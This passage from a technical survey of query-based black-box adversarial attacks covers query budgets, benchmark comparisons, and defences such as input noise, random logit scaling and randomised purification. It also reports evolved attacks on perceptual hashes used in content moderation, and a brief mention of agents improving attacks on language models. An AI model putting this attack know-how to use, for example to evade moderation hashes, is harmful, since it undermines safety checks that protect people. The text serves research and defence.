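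Testing this search's 200 candidates with 8,000 queries on each of eight images takes about 13 million queries, while AutoDA's 50 runs could use 25 billion. But GPT-3.5 had more help. The prompt listed the useful operations, including the dot product and the norm, and suggested using s to control the step size. Its training data may also have included published attacks. Guo and colleagues estimate that their approach takes one to two days, compared with one to two months for designing an attack by hand or building a system like AutoDA.

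They then tested the best program from the last generation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the same ResNet-18 network as in the search. The table gives the mean l2 distance, followed by the success rate, which is the share of images with a distance below 0.5. The grid-search version of HopSkipJump differs from the default only in how it searches for the step size.

| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
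|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.91, 14.7% | 1.09, 26.2% | 0.45, 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 2.05, 9.2% | 1.28, 16.1% | 0.90, 24.6% |
| HopSkipJump, grid search | 2.65, 7.9% | 1.65, 13.9% | 1.13, 19.6% |
| L-AutoDA | 1.52, 0.0% | 0.62, 0.5% | 0.34, 80.3% |

After 2,500 queries, L-AutoDA had the smallest mean distance but had not succeeded on a single image. This is possible because its distances were nearly all around 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 1.27 for the Boundary Attack and 1.09 for HopSkipJump. The other attacks did well on some images and badly on others.

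The success rates therefore depend heavily on the limit of 0.5. L-AutoDA's mean and standard deviation after 5,000 queries imply that it had brought at least 86 per cent of the images below a distance of 1.0. HopSkipJump's median at that point was 1.25, so it had done the same for fewer than half. L-AutoDA had almost no successes with the limit of 0.5, but would have clearly led HopSkipJump with a limit of 1.0.

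The evolved program's formula probably explains why the distances were so uniform. Lowering s shortens the inward and sideways moves in the same proportion, so it hardly affects the chance that the model misclassifies the proposed image. If the boundary is flat and its closest point is 0.2 from the source image, this chance stays at about 40 per cent for most of the attack. The rule adjusts s towards a success rate of 25 per cent, so it lengthens the steps until more proposals fail because they are no closer to the source image. Whether a proposal is closer depends on the current distance and the number of pixels, not on the model, so the attack progresses at about the same speed on every image.

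The search did not penalize this slow start, because a candidate's fitness was its average distance after 8,000 queries. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the program gives up early efficiency for better results later, particularly after 8,000 queries. An attacker limited to 2,500 queries would need a search that measures fitness at that point.

Using only eight images also made the fitness values unreliable. The final program still led on 1,000 images after 10,000 queries, so it had not simply overfit the eight. But the noise makes the course of the evolution hard to interpret. Some candidates beat HopSkipJump in the first generation, which Guo and colleagues attribute partly to the small sample. The paper gives two different generations, the sixth and the thirteenth, for when L-AutoDA overtook both human-designed attacks.

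The comparison leaves out AutoDA and Sign-OPT, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 found a better program than random search had. HopSkipJump was also a weak baseline here. Its median distance was still 2.02 after 2,500 queries, whereas its inventors had reported 0.559 on CIFAR-10 after 1,000. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the program on other networks.

### Evolving programs against perceptual hashes

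By 2026, researchers were applying the same kind of search to perceptual hashes. A perceptual hash turns an image into a string of bits, and similar images get similar strings. Online services use these hashes, for example in content moderation, to recognise copies of known images even if someone has resized or recompressed them.

An attacker can try to move an image's hash away from its original value or towards the hash of a different image. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a query loop much like the one for classifiers. The attacker submits a changed image, receives its hash, and uses the distance between hashes to choose the next change. A common measure is the normalised Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. If 24 of 96 bits differ, the distance is 0.25. This distance gives the attacker more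 information than a label would, but it changes in discrete steps, so very small changes to the image often leave it unchanged.

Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, used a language model to evolve whole attack programs. Each program had to change one image until its hash was close enough to another image's hash. They scored each program on a combination of the share of images that came close enough, the number of queries, and the l2 distance from the original image. Unlike the fitness in L-AutoDA, this score rewards a program for using fewer queries.

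The researchers tested the programs on 30 pairs of ImageNet images and four hashes: pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. The evolved programs succeeded about as often as existing black-box attacks or more often, with substantially fewer queries and smaller perturbations. The table shows how much the best evolved program reduced the combined score (lower is better) compared with the best starting program. The researchers had already optimised the starting programs.

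| Hash | Reduction in combined score |
|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 41.2% |
| PDQ | 38.3% |
| pHash | 34.0% |
| PhotoDNA | 8.1% |

The combined score can improve through any of the three quantities, so a 41.2 per cent reduction in the score doesn't necessarily mean 41.2 per cent fewer queries. The gain on PhotoDNA may be small because PhotoDNA is harder to attack, or because the starting program was already close to the best available.

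With only 30 pairs in the sample, a single pair changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points. The abstract does not specify whether the same pairs were used for both the evolution and the final test. If they were, part of the programs' advantage may come from features of those particular images, in which case the gains on new images would be smaller. Guo and colleagues' test on 1,000 images is more informative about performance on new images, even though their search used only eight.

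### Tuning and recombining known attacks

Searching for attack procedures is still unusual. Most evolutionary attacks search for a single adversarial input, and *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's usual candidates as things like perturbations and prompts. An evolved procedure can attack any number of images, unlike an evolved perturbation, which works on one.

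Automatic tuning is a more modest option, in which people design the procedure and a program chooses its settings. Duwe and colleagues did this with DACES, their attack that draws groups of perturbations from a normal distribution. It has more than a dozen settings, such as how many perturbations to draw in each round and how fast to move the centre of the distribution. The program scored each combination of settings by the perturbation sizes over the whole attack, which avoids L-AutoDA's problem of rewarding only the result at one query count.

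On seven ImageNet networks, DACES had the best average result by this measure among the five attacks compared. But Duwe and colleagues had tuned it on four of those networks, while the other attacks used their published settings, so some of its lead may come from the tuning rather than the design. The other three networks, which had been trained on adversarial examples, are a fairer test, and DACES still led on two of them.

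The ImageNet settings transferred less well to the smaller images of CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Duwe and colleagues changed only the initial spread of the perturbations, which they reduced to a tenth. HopSkipJump beat DACES by a wide margin on three of the four networks. On a ResNet-50, DACES's median distance after 10,000 queries was 0.45, compared with 0.11 for HopSkipJump.

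AI agents can now also rewrite and test attack code on their own. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents improved algorithms for white-box attacks on language models, mostly by recombining known ideas. It also cites AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark of 75 defences against adversarial examples, where the best agents broke 21 per cent of the real-world defences and 75 per cent of those written in the style of hacking-competition puzzles.

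## How many queries does each phase use, and which attacks need fewest?

HopSkipJump needs 1,752 queries to reduce the median perturbation to an l2 distance of 10, and OPT needs 9,731. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 classifier with 500 images. They also recorded how each attack divided its queries between single checks, which test one point, and distance measurements, which locate the boundary along a line. For l∞ attacks, they counted the queries needed to reduce the median perturbation to 8/255.

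| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Single checks | Distance measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 2% | 98% |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | 4,555 | 100% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | l2 | 2,873 | 77% | 23% |
| HopSkipJump | l2 | 1,752 | 93% | 7% |
| HopSkipJump | l∞ | 3,591 | 92% | 8% |
| RayS | l∞ | 328 | 36% | 64% |

An l2 distance of 10, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between six and seven steps out of 255. The l2 query totals therefore describe the early part of an attack, and the attacks could rank differently for smaller perturbations.

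### Where could an attacker save queries?

A better line search can save at most the queries an attack uses for line search, which are 64 per cent of the total for RayS but only 7 per cent for HopSkipJump. Halving the number of single checks in HopSkipJump would save 46 per cent of its queries.

Multiplying the totals by the shares gives rough per-iteration figures. HopSkipJump uses about 1,630 single checks over eight iterations, starting at 100 per iteration and increasing. Sign-OPT uses about 2,210 over eleven iterations, at 200 per iteration. Sign-OPT's line searches use more queries, about 60 per iteration compared with about 15 for HopSkipJump, because every trial step requires a full distance measurement.

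HopSkipJump's 15 queries depend on its binary-search tolerance, which Debenedetti and colleagues made 10,000 times looser than the default because this gave better results. On a 224 × 224 image, the looser tolerance shortens each search from 26 queries to 13, saving about 100 queries over eight iterations, or 6 per cent of the total. It also makes the random probes 10,000 times longer, which may matter more. At a distance of 10, the default probe changes each number in the image by about 0.0000002, only about three times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1. Rounding may therefore have spoiled some of the answers.

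Each check takes one query, so an attacker can save queries only by making fewer checks or learning more from each one, for example by sampling in fewer dimensions or following a surrogate's gradient. The Boundary Attack learns little from rejected proposals, and the model returned the correct label, meaning the proposal was rejected, for 84 per cent of its queries.

RayS, by contrast, spends 64 per cent of its queries on measuring distance, or 1.8 for every query that checks a flip. If a binary search takes 7 to 10 queries, between one flip in four and one in six leads to a search. ADBA's largest query saving over RayS is 58 per cent, close to the share RayS spends on measurement.

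Debenedetti and colleagues also saved queries here by combining their early stopping rule for RayS with a scan in large steps followed by one in small steps. Their reported reductions imply a total of about 215 queries instead of 328. The saving comes from stopping early, because one large step is often enough to show that the new direction is much better.

### Which attacks win direct comparisons?

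BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, covers many more attacks. Its ImageNet tests use 1,000 images, one from each class, and include targeted and untargeted attacks under both norms. It records each attack's success rate and its average and median number of queries.

Against a ResNet-50, CISA was the best decision-based attack, with the highest success rate and the lowest average query count in all four settings. It uses a surrogate model to help estimate the gradient. RayS was the best decision-based attack that relied on random search. MCG, which also uses a surrogate, was the best score-based attack. The success of surrogates is consistent with attacks like HopSkipJump using most of their queries to choose a direction, since a surrogate improves that choice.

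The benchmark is an imperfect guide to which attack needs the fewest queries. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, even those designed for only one, so a low rank under one norm may only mean that the attack was designed for the other. ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resisted the attacks better than a ResNet-50, so query counts on the ResNet-50 understate the effort needed against them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this resistance to smoother decision boundaries. Images far from the boundary took more queries with every kind of attack.

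BlackboxBench includes attacks published up to 2023, so it leaves out ARS-OPT and DACES, the 2026 attack by Duwe and colleagues. DACES is based on CMA-ES, a general optimisation method, and draws a group of candidate images in each round.

Testing every candidate would be expensive. With 23 candidates per round, 30,000 queries would last only about 1,300 rounds. DACES therefore tests more candidates as the attack approaches the boundary:

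1. At first, the attacker tests only the candidate closest to the source image and assumes that the model misclassifies the others too. This continues until the closest candidate gets the correct label.
2. The attacker then tests the six closest candidates in each round.
3. When at least three quarters of those six get the correct label, the attacker tests all 23. If the share falls again, the attacker goes back to testing six.

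Duwe and colleagues report that this allows 80 per cent more rounds within the same budget, which works out at about 13 queries per round instead of 23. The idea resembles using single checks to avoid distance measurements. The attacker knows each candidate's distance from the source image without a query, and asks for its label only when the answer is uncertain enough to be useful.

Each attack's score is the area under its curve of distance against queries, over 30,000 queries. The table shows this area divided by 30,000, which is the average distance during the attack. CGBA-H is the variant of CGBA that starts with a shorter arc. The Triangle Attack finds new points by adjusting the angles of a triangle whose corners include the source image and the current adversarial image. The Evolutionary Attack is the random-walk attack by Dong and colleagues.

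| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Seven ImageNet networks | Four CIFAR-100 networks | Seconds per ImageNet attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 25.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 4.1 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.2 | not comparable |
| CGBA-H | 12.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 75.2 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.4 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 126.0 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 7.1 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 300.5 |

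CGBA-H had the worst ImageNet average, although it was the best attack on three of the seven networks. On the vision transformer, its average distance was less than half DACES's. In the results, DACES had only the third-best average on CIFAR-100, behind CGBA-H and HopSkipJump, although according to the abstract it had the best average on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The best attack also depended on the query budget. On the ResNets, the Triangle Attack led for about the first 3,000 queries and DACES led after that.

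No attack was best on every image. Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each ImageNet image, and the average was 1.44. When they left out DACES, the average rose to 2.26. An evaluator who wants the tightest estimate of a model's robustness should therefore run several attacks, even if one of them has the best average.

### Does the fastest attack need the fewest queries?

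Every attack in the table made the same 30,000 queries, so the running times measure how fast each attack processed queries, not how few it needed. DACES processed about 1,200 queries a second and the Evolutionary Attack about 100. A graphics card can classify many images at once, and DACES sends it up to 23 at a time. The Evolutionary Attack sends only one at a time because it needs the result for each image before it can generate the next.

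HopSkipJump is missing from the main time comparison because its original code runs on a CPU. On a CPU, DACES took 4,332 seconds per image, only slightly less than HopSkipJump's 4,743. HopSkipJump should also run well on a GPU, since its individual checks don't depend on one another. By a rough calculation with its default settings, HopSkipJump needs about 1,700 sequential rounds to make 30,000 queries, while DACES needs about 2,300. DACES's threefold speed advantage over the next fastest attack is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a version of HopSkipJump rewritten for a GPU.

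### Why do published baselines conflict?

On ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues found that HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. In the L-AutoDA experiments on CIFAR-10 by Guo and colleagues, the Boundary Attack did better, with a mean distance of 0.45 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.90 for HopSkipJump.

The medians are in the same order, at 0.37 against 0.86, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the reversal. The success threshold doesn't explain it either, because it affects neither the mean nor the median.

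The dataset doesn't explain it either. In the HopSkipJump paper's tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump's median was 0.21 after 5,000 queries and the Boundary Attack's was 2.34. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.13 and 0.27. The network used by Guo and colleagues might have been harder to attack, but then the other attacks would have done badly too, and L-AutoDA reached a median of 0.29 on the same images.

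Starting points are a more plausible cause and may have slowed the attack, but they probably don't account for a threefold difference. Guo and colleagues started every attack from the same set of ten images with other labels, whereas HopSkipJump normally starts an untargeted attack from a noisy copy of the source image. A photograph of something else can be much farther from the source. But a targeted HopSkipJump attack also starts from another photograph and has a harder goal, and its inventors still reported a median distance of 0.41 on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries. Guo and colleagues' untargeted version was at 1.25 after the same number of queries.

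The remaining possible explanations are the code and its settings. Guo and colleagues used the default binary-search tolerance, which Debenedetti and colleagues had loosened by a factor of 10,000. But the original HopSkipJump experiments also used the default and got much better results. The grid-search version of HopSkipJump did about a quarter worse than the default version, so the step-size search matters, but its effect is also too small to explain the gap. The most likely remaining explanation is a difference between two implementations of HopSkipJump, though nobody has tested this.

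The Boundary Attack's results vary just as much. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the HopSkipJump paper reported a median distance of 32 for it after 5,000 queries, compared with 14 for OPT. With the Boundary Attack, Debenedetti and colleagues reached a median of 10 in 4,555 queries, less than half as many as OPT needed. The ranking of the two attacks reversed even though the dataset, type of network, norm and statistic were the same. Guo and colleagues also got better results from the Boundary Attack than the HopSkipJump paper reported. Later versions of the attack's code, or their settings, may be better than the version available in 2019.

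CGBA clearly beat SurFree on a ResNet-50 in its designers' tests. Duwe and colleagues say the standard version failed in most of their own tests, so they used CGBA-H throughout. On the ResNet-50, CGBA-H's average distance was three times HopSkipJump's. The designers had intended CGBA-H for targeted attacks, so it may be a poor choice for an untargeted attack on this network.

A fair comparison therefore has to give every attack the same images and starting points, and use an implementation that reproduces the attack's published results. The last requirement is most often missing, and a researcher can check it with little effort by repeating one published experiment before starting new ones. Each attack also needs the same opportunity for tuning, which the attacks compared with DACES did not have.

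The number of images also affects the comparison. When Guo and colleagues tested the two versions of HopSkipJump on eight images with 8,000 queries, the grid-search version was slightly better, at 1.28 against 1.36. On 1,000 images, it was clearly worse at every query count they reported.

Comparing attacks at a single query count can mislead, even if everything else is equal. AutoDA's programs did better than Sign-OPT for about the first 7,000 queries and then fell behind, so they would win a comparison at 5,000 queries and lose one at 20,000. Publishing the whole curve of distance against queries avoids this problem, and reporting the spread between images shows whether an attack works equally well on all of them or very well on some and badly on others.

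### What if some answers cost more than others?

All these comparisons count every query equally. Suppose instead that a query has weight c when the model returns the correct label and weight 1 when it misclassifies the image. For most l2 attacks, about half the queries then have the larger weight, c: 51 per cent for OPT, 53 per cent for Sign-OPT and 54 per cent for HopSkipJump. Each query in a binary search is about equally likely to land on either side of the boundary, as is a random probe around a point on a flat boundary.

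When all queries count equally, the attacker learns most from a query whose two possible answers are equally likely. The answer halves the interval that contains the boundary, which gives one bit of information. When some queries count more than others, the attacker should instead try to learn as much as possible relative to how much each query counts.

If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of 1,000 steps, a binary search takes about ten queries, of which about five are correctly classified. A scan that starts at the misclassified end and moves inwards one step at a time makes about 500 misclassified queries on average, then stops at the first correctly classified one. If a correctly classified query has c = 1,000 times the weight of a misclassified one, the binary search has a total weight of about 5,000 and the scan about 1,500, even though the scan makes 50 times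 as many queries.

Scanning the interval one step at a time until a query is flagged solves the egg-dropping puzzle with a single egg, and Debenedetti and colleagues use this full scan when only flagged queries count. With two eggs, meaning two flagged queries, the attacker can scan in jumps of about 32 steps and then search the last block one step at a time. This takes about 31 unflagged queries and two flagged ones. If each flagged query counts as c = 100 unflagged ones, the total is about 230 for the two-stage scan, 500 for binary search and 600 for the full scan. In general, an attacker who accepts k flagged queries needs on the order of N^(1/k) queries to search an interval of N steps.

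Changing the number of stages adapts the search to c only crudely. Salmani and colleagues adjust it continuously by dividing the interval in the ratio 1 to c, with the smaller part next to the misclassified end. If c is 3, the attacker queries a quarter of the way from that end. The query costs 3 if the boundary lies in the first quarter, which has probability 1/4, and 1 otherwise. Its expected cost is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, compared with 2 at the midpoint. It yields 0.81 bits instead of 1, but the cost per bit still falls from 2 to 1.85.

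With c = 1, the method is ordinary binary search, and as c grows without limit it becomes the one-step scan. Salmani and colleagues prove that if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the path, the expected cost is at most on the order of

c × log(1/η) / log(c + 1),

where η is the tolerance as a fraction of the path's length. The cost of binary search is on the order of c × log(1/η), so the saving grows with the logarithm of c.

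The proof shows that the average cost of a query equals the expected reduction in the bound on the remaining cost. The average cost is 2c/(c + 1). With probability 1/(c + 1), the boundary is in the small part, which makes the interval c + 1 times shorter and reduces the bound by 2c. The expected reduction is therefore also 2c/(c + 1).

The theorem gives an upper bound and doesn't show that 1 to c is the best ratio. For c below about 12, the bound from the proof is higher than the cost of binary search, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a saving. The table gives the expected cost per bit for the values of c that Salmani and colleagues used in their main experiments. The last column uses the ratio with the lowest cost per bit. These figures are calculated directly from the formula for the information in a yes-or-no answer and don't appear in the paper.

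| c | Midpoint | Ratio 1 to c | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 175 | 132 |

The ratio 1 to c is close to the best for small c but somewhat too cautious for large c. When c is 1,000, the best ratio is about 1 to 190. For short searches, the difference mostly disappears. The 1,000-step scan has a total of about 1,500, and no method could find the boundary with an average total below about 1,300.

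In a test on 100 ImageNet images with c = 1,000, Salmani and colleagues found that binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method, compared with 2.9 times in the calculation. The calculation assumes that the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, which may explain part of the gap. An attacker who expects the boundary to be near one end should query the point where the probability of a high-cost answer is 1/(c + 1). When costs are equal (c = 1), this point is the median of the likely distances, which ADBA uses instead of the midpoint.

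### How can an attacker reweight gradient samples?

HopSkipJump uses 93 per cent of its queries on single checks, so a better line search helps it little. Debenedetti and colleagues considered these checks hard to improve, because their answers are split evenly unless the attacker already knows the shape of the boundary. They instead switched to OPT's method, which estimates the gradient from measured distances, and used scans to measure those distances.

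OPT is the least efficient of the four l2 attacks when all queries cost the same. With scans, however, it needed only 686 expensive queries to reach a distance of 10, compared with 953 for HopSkipJump. It also made about 1.7 million cheap queries, so its total cost is lower than HopSkipJump's only if an expensive query costs more than about 6,300 times as much as a cheap one.

Salmani and colleagues check each random probe with one query, as HopSkipJump does, but centre the probes a short distance from the boundary point, away from the source image and inside the misclassified region. More of the probes are then misclassified, and fewer return the original class, which is the answer the attacker wants to avoid. If a share p of the probes are misclassified, the attacker adds their directions with weight 1 − p and subtracts the others with weight p. With p = 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9,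 so each of the rarer original-class answers counts nine times as much.

HopSkipJump's correction for labels that happen to be lopsided produces weights in the same proportion, but here the attacker makes the labels lopsided on purpose. Salmani and colleagues prove that these weights are the best choice on a flat boundary, and they give a formula for the best distance to move.

For images with many dimensions and c = 1,000, their formula implies that the attacker should move far enough for about 99.6 per cent of probes to return the lower-cost answer. The average cost of a probe then falls from about 500 to 5, so the attacker can make 100 times as many for the same total cost. Each probe contributes about one-eighteenth as much to the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. Overall, the squared cosine rises by a factor of 5.5 and the cosine by a factor of about 2.4. With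 c = 2, the cosine rises by only 3 per cent.

The best distance also depends on the angle between the boundary and the line to the source image, and the attacker doesn't know this angle. Salmani and colleagues assume that the line gets closer to perpendicular to the boundary as the attack proceeds, at a rate set by one new parameter. They chose the parameter's value for each attack using 20 images and c = 1,000, so it may not suit other models or values of c.

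*A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026), the conference version, reports that the two changes reduce perturbation size by up to 40 per cent in some settings. Some reductions in the 2025 preprint are larger. The table gives the preprint's median l2 distances on a vision transformer with c = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000. GeoDA estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and then searches along it from the source image.

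| Attack | Unchanged | New line search | New sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 16.12 | 6.35 | not applicable | not applicable |
| HopSkipJump | 22.46 | 18.79 | 11.28 | 10.74 |
| GeoDA | 9.83 | 8.78 | 5.12 | 4.35 |
| CGBA | 9.67 | 8.24 | 5.46 | 5.61 |

Improving a phase reduces the distance more when that phase uses a larger share of the queries. For HopSkipJump, the new line search reduces the distance by 16 per cent and the new sampling by 50 per cent. SurFree doesn't estimate gradients, so it uses all its queries for searching, and changing the line search alone reduces its distance by 61 per cent.

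However, the preprint's HopSkipJump baseline is inconsistent. The unchanged attack ignores c, so its results for different values of c should depend only on how many queries the budget allows. If half the queries count as c and the rest as 1, a budget of 250,000 with c = 1,000 allows about 500 queries, and the median distance was 22.5. A budget of 150,000 with c = 100 allows about 3,000 queries, and the distance was 4.2. But a budget of 10,000 with c = 2 allows about 6,700 queries, and the distance was 18.3. The attack can't have done so much worse with more than twice as many queries unless something else in the set-up had changed. With c = 2, the new sampling reduced the distance from 18.3 to 2.7, the largest improvement for any attack on this network. A gradient estimate that is 3 per cent more accurate can't plausibly explain that improvement.

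## Which defences disrupt which phase?

An attacker learns about a model by comparing its outputs for different queries. A defender can make those comparisons unreliable, or recognise that the queries belong together and block them. Random changes to the inputs or scores mainly disrupt gradient estimation, while wrong labels do the most harm during line search. Detection relies on the pattern that all phases together leave in the query history.

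### Noise in the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the model classifies it. Let ν be the typical change this makes to each number in the image, and v₁ and v₂ the random vectors in two queries. The attacker's finite difference then becomes

(f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)) / μ.

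If f is roughly linear near x, the numerator is the sum of a signal, μ(∇f · u), and an error, ν(∇f · (v₁ − v₂)). All three random vectors come from the same distribution, so the error is typically √2 × ν/μ times as large as the signal, whatever the size of the image. NES changes each pixel value by about 0.001. If the defender's noise is 0.02, ν/μ is about 20 and the error is typically about 28 times as large as the signal.

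By the same approximation, an equally accurate gradient estimate takes about 1 + 2(ν/μ)² times as many random directions. That is 3 times as many when noise and probe are the same size, and 801 times when ν/μ is 20. The bound on the number of queries in the paper's main theorem grows similarly, with (ν/μ + √2/2)², so it is 858 times larger at a ratio of 20 than without noise. But this is an upper bound, so it shows only that the attack may be slow.

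With noise of 0.02, a probe of 0.001 and at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 48 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 76 per cent of ImageNet images. Square Attack, which makes much larger changes, failed on 30 and 35 per cent.

Averaging M repeats of each query divides the attacker's error by only √M, and ten repeats still leave it about 9 times as large as the signal. When Qin and colleagues raised the query budget tenfold to allow ten repeats, NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 48 to 34 per cent, but the average successful attack took 5,763 queries instead of 1,448. With the budget fixed at 10,000 queries, ten repeats made NES slightly worse on ImageNet because it could take fewer steps, but they reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 35 to 17 per cent.

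Lengthening the probe raises its ratio to the noise without extra queries. When noise and probe were both 0.01, NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. But a long probe gives a less accurate slope estimate on a curved function. On ImageNet, lengthening it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5 to 23 per cent. The defender therefore wants enough noise to force the attacker to use probes long enough to lose accuracy.

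Noise also lowers the model's own accuracy, which limits how much the defence can add. Noise of 0.02 reduced accuracy from 96.6 to 93.6 per cent on a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9 to 73.0 per cent on an ImageNet network. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on noisy images, which let them raise the noise to 0.05 with accuracies of 92.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 71.2 per cent on ImageNet.

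### Randomly scaled scores

A defender can randomise the scores without changing any label. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, by a positive number m drawn at random for each query. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power m and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so the order of the classes stays the same.

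The source image from the first section has scores of cat 0.70, dog 0.20 and bus 0.10, so S = −0.50. With m = 0.5, the scores become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and S appears to be −0.24. The first altered image scored 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which raises the true S to −0.30. If its query gets m = 2, however, S appears to be −0.59. A random-search attacker would then reject the change, and a gradient estimator would subtract a direction that it should add.

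The table shows attack success rates that Dashtbani and colleagues measured on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an l∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. They drew m uniformly from 0.5 to 1,000.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise of 0.02 | Random scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 67.6% | 48.5% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 53.3% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 21.4% |
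| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 48.5% |
| Loss of accuracy | none | 2.1 points | none |

The bandit attack probably does so badly because it carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next, so a false difference also affects later steps. Square Attack's remaining successes took only 14 queries on average. Its first changes use the whole perturbation budget, and on many images they seem to push the image across the decision boundary before the attack needs feedback. A defence that only corrupts feedback cannot prevent these early successes.

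With this range, about 99 per cent of the multipliers are above 10, which usually pushes the top probability close to 1, so the attacker learns little more than the label. This is also why averaging helped so little. On a CIFAR-10 network, ten repeats per step raised Square Attack's success rate only from 36 to 43 per cent, compared with a rise from 40 to 55 per cent when the range was 0.5 to 10.

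Random scaling does nothing against decision-based attacks, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can ignore the scores and run HopSkipJump, which needs more queries. A service could force attackers to do this by withholding its scores, so random scaling is useful mainly when customers need the scores. But those customers receive the distorted scores too. On a CIFAR-10 network, random scaling raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

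### Randomised purification

A purifier is a network that tries to turn an adversarial image back into the original before the classifier sees it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense*, found that a single fixed purifier gives almost no protection against query-based attacks. The attacker can treat the purifier and classifier as one function and search for its adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 0.9 per cent without a defence and to 2.1 per cent with a fixed purifier called DISCO. Spatial smoothing, a fixed filter, made the attack faster. After 200 queries, accuracy was 5.7 per cent with smoothing and 26.6 per cent without it.

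PuriDefense cuts the image into patches and passes each one through a purifier picked at random from a pool. Each patch goes through only one purifier, so a larger pool doesn't slow the service down. Even two queries with the same image usually go through different combinations of purifiers, so when the attacker changes the image and compares scores, the difference includes an error unrelated to the change. The convergence bound again contains the ratio ν/μ, where ν is now the largest difference between the outputs of two purifiers. With a fixed purifier, ν is zero and this part of the protection disappears.

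With PuriDefense, accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack was 67.8 per cent. The defence also affects decision-based attacks, because it changes the input and therefore some of the labels the network returns. The Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 60.0 per cent on the undefended network and to 82.9 per cent with PuriDefense, although 2,500 queries is a small budget for that attack.

Guo and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.8 per cent for the undefended network to 84.1 per cent with the defence, though they describe the two as comparable. This loss is more than three times what Qin and colleagues measured for noise of 0.02 on CIFAR-10.

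### One wrong label in a binary search

Suppose the source image is at 0 on a line, a misclassified image is at 1, and the boundary is at 0.3. The model should misclassify the first query, at 0.5, but noise makes it return the correct label. The attacker concludes that the boundary lies beyond 0.5 and discards the half of the line that contains it. The model misclassifies the next nine points, as it would without noise, so the search closes in on 0.5 instead of 0.3.

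The measured distance is now two thirds too large. The supposed boundary point also lies well inside the misclassified region, so nearly all short probes around it return the same answer and the next gradient estimate fails. A wrong answer to the tenth query would have moved the result by only about 0.001.

If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, a 10-query search contains at least one error 40 per cent of the time, and a 26-query search 74 per cent of the time. Gradient estimation tolerates such errors much better because it averages over many labels. According to the formula in *PopSkipJump*, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many probes when a share e of the answers is wrong, which is 23 per cent more when 5 per cent are wrong.

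On MNIST, flipping 5 per cent of the returned labels more than tripled HopSkipJump's median distance. Sending each query three times and taking the majority label brought the distance almost back to normal, but roughly tripled the number of queries. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the same method still left the distance at about twice its normal value.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with one that tolerates noisy answers and never permanently rules out any part of the line. The attacker keeps a probability for each possible boundary position and noise level, queries the point expected to give the most information, and updates the probabilities after each answer. The search ends when ten more queries would reduce the number needed for the following gradient estimate by ten or fewer. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, this attack did as well as HopSkipJump does without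 noise. It used about 37 per cent more queries than the HopSkipJump runs that failed.

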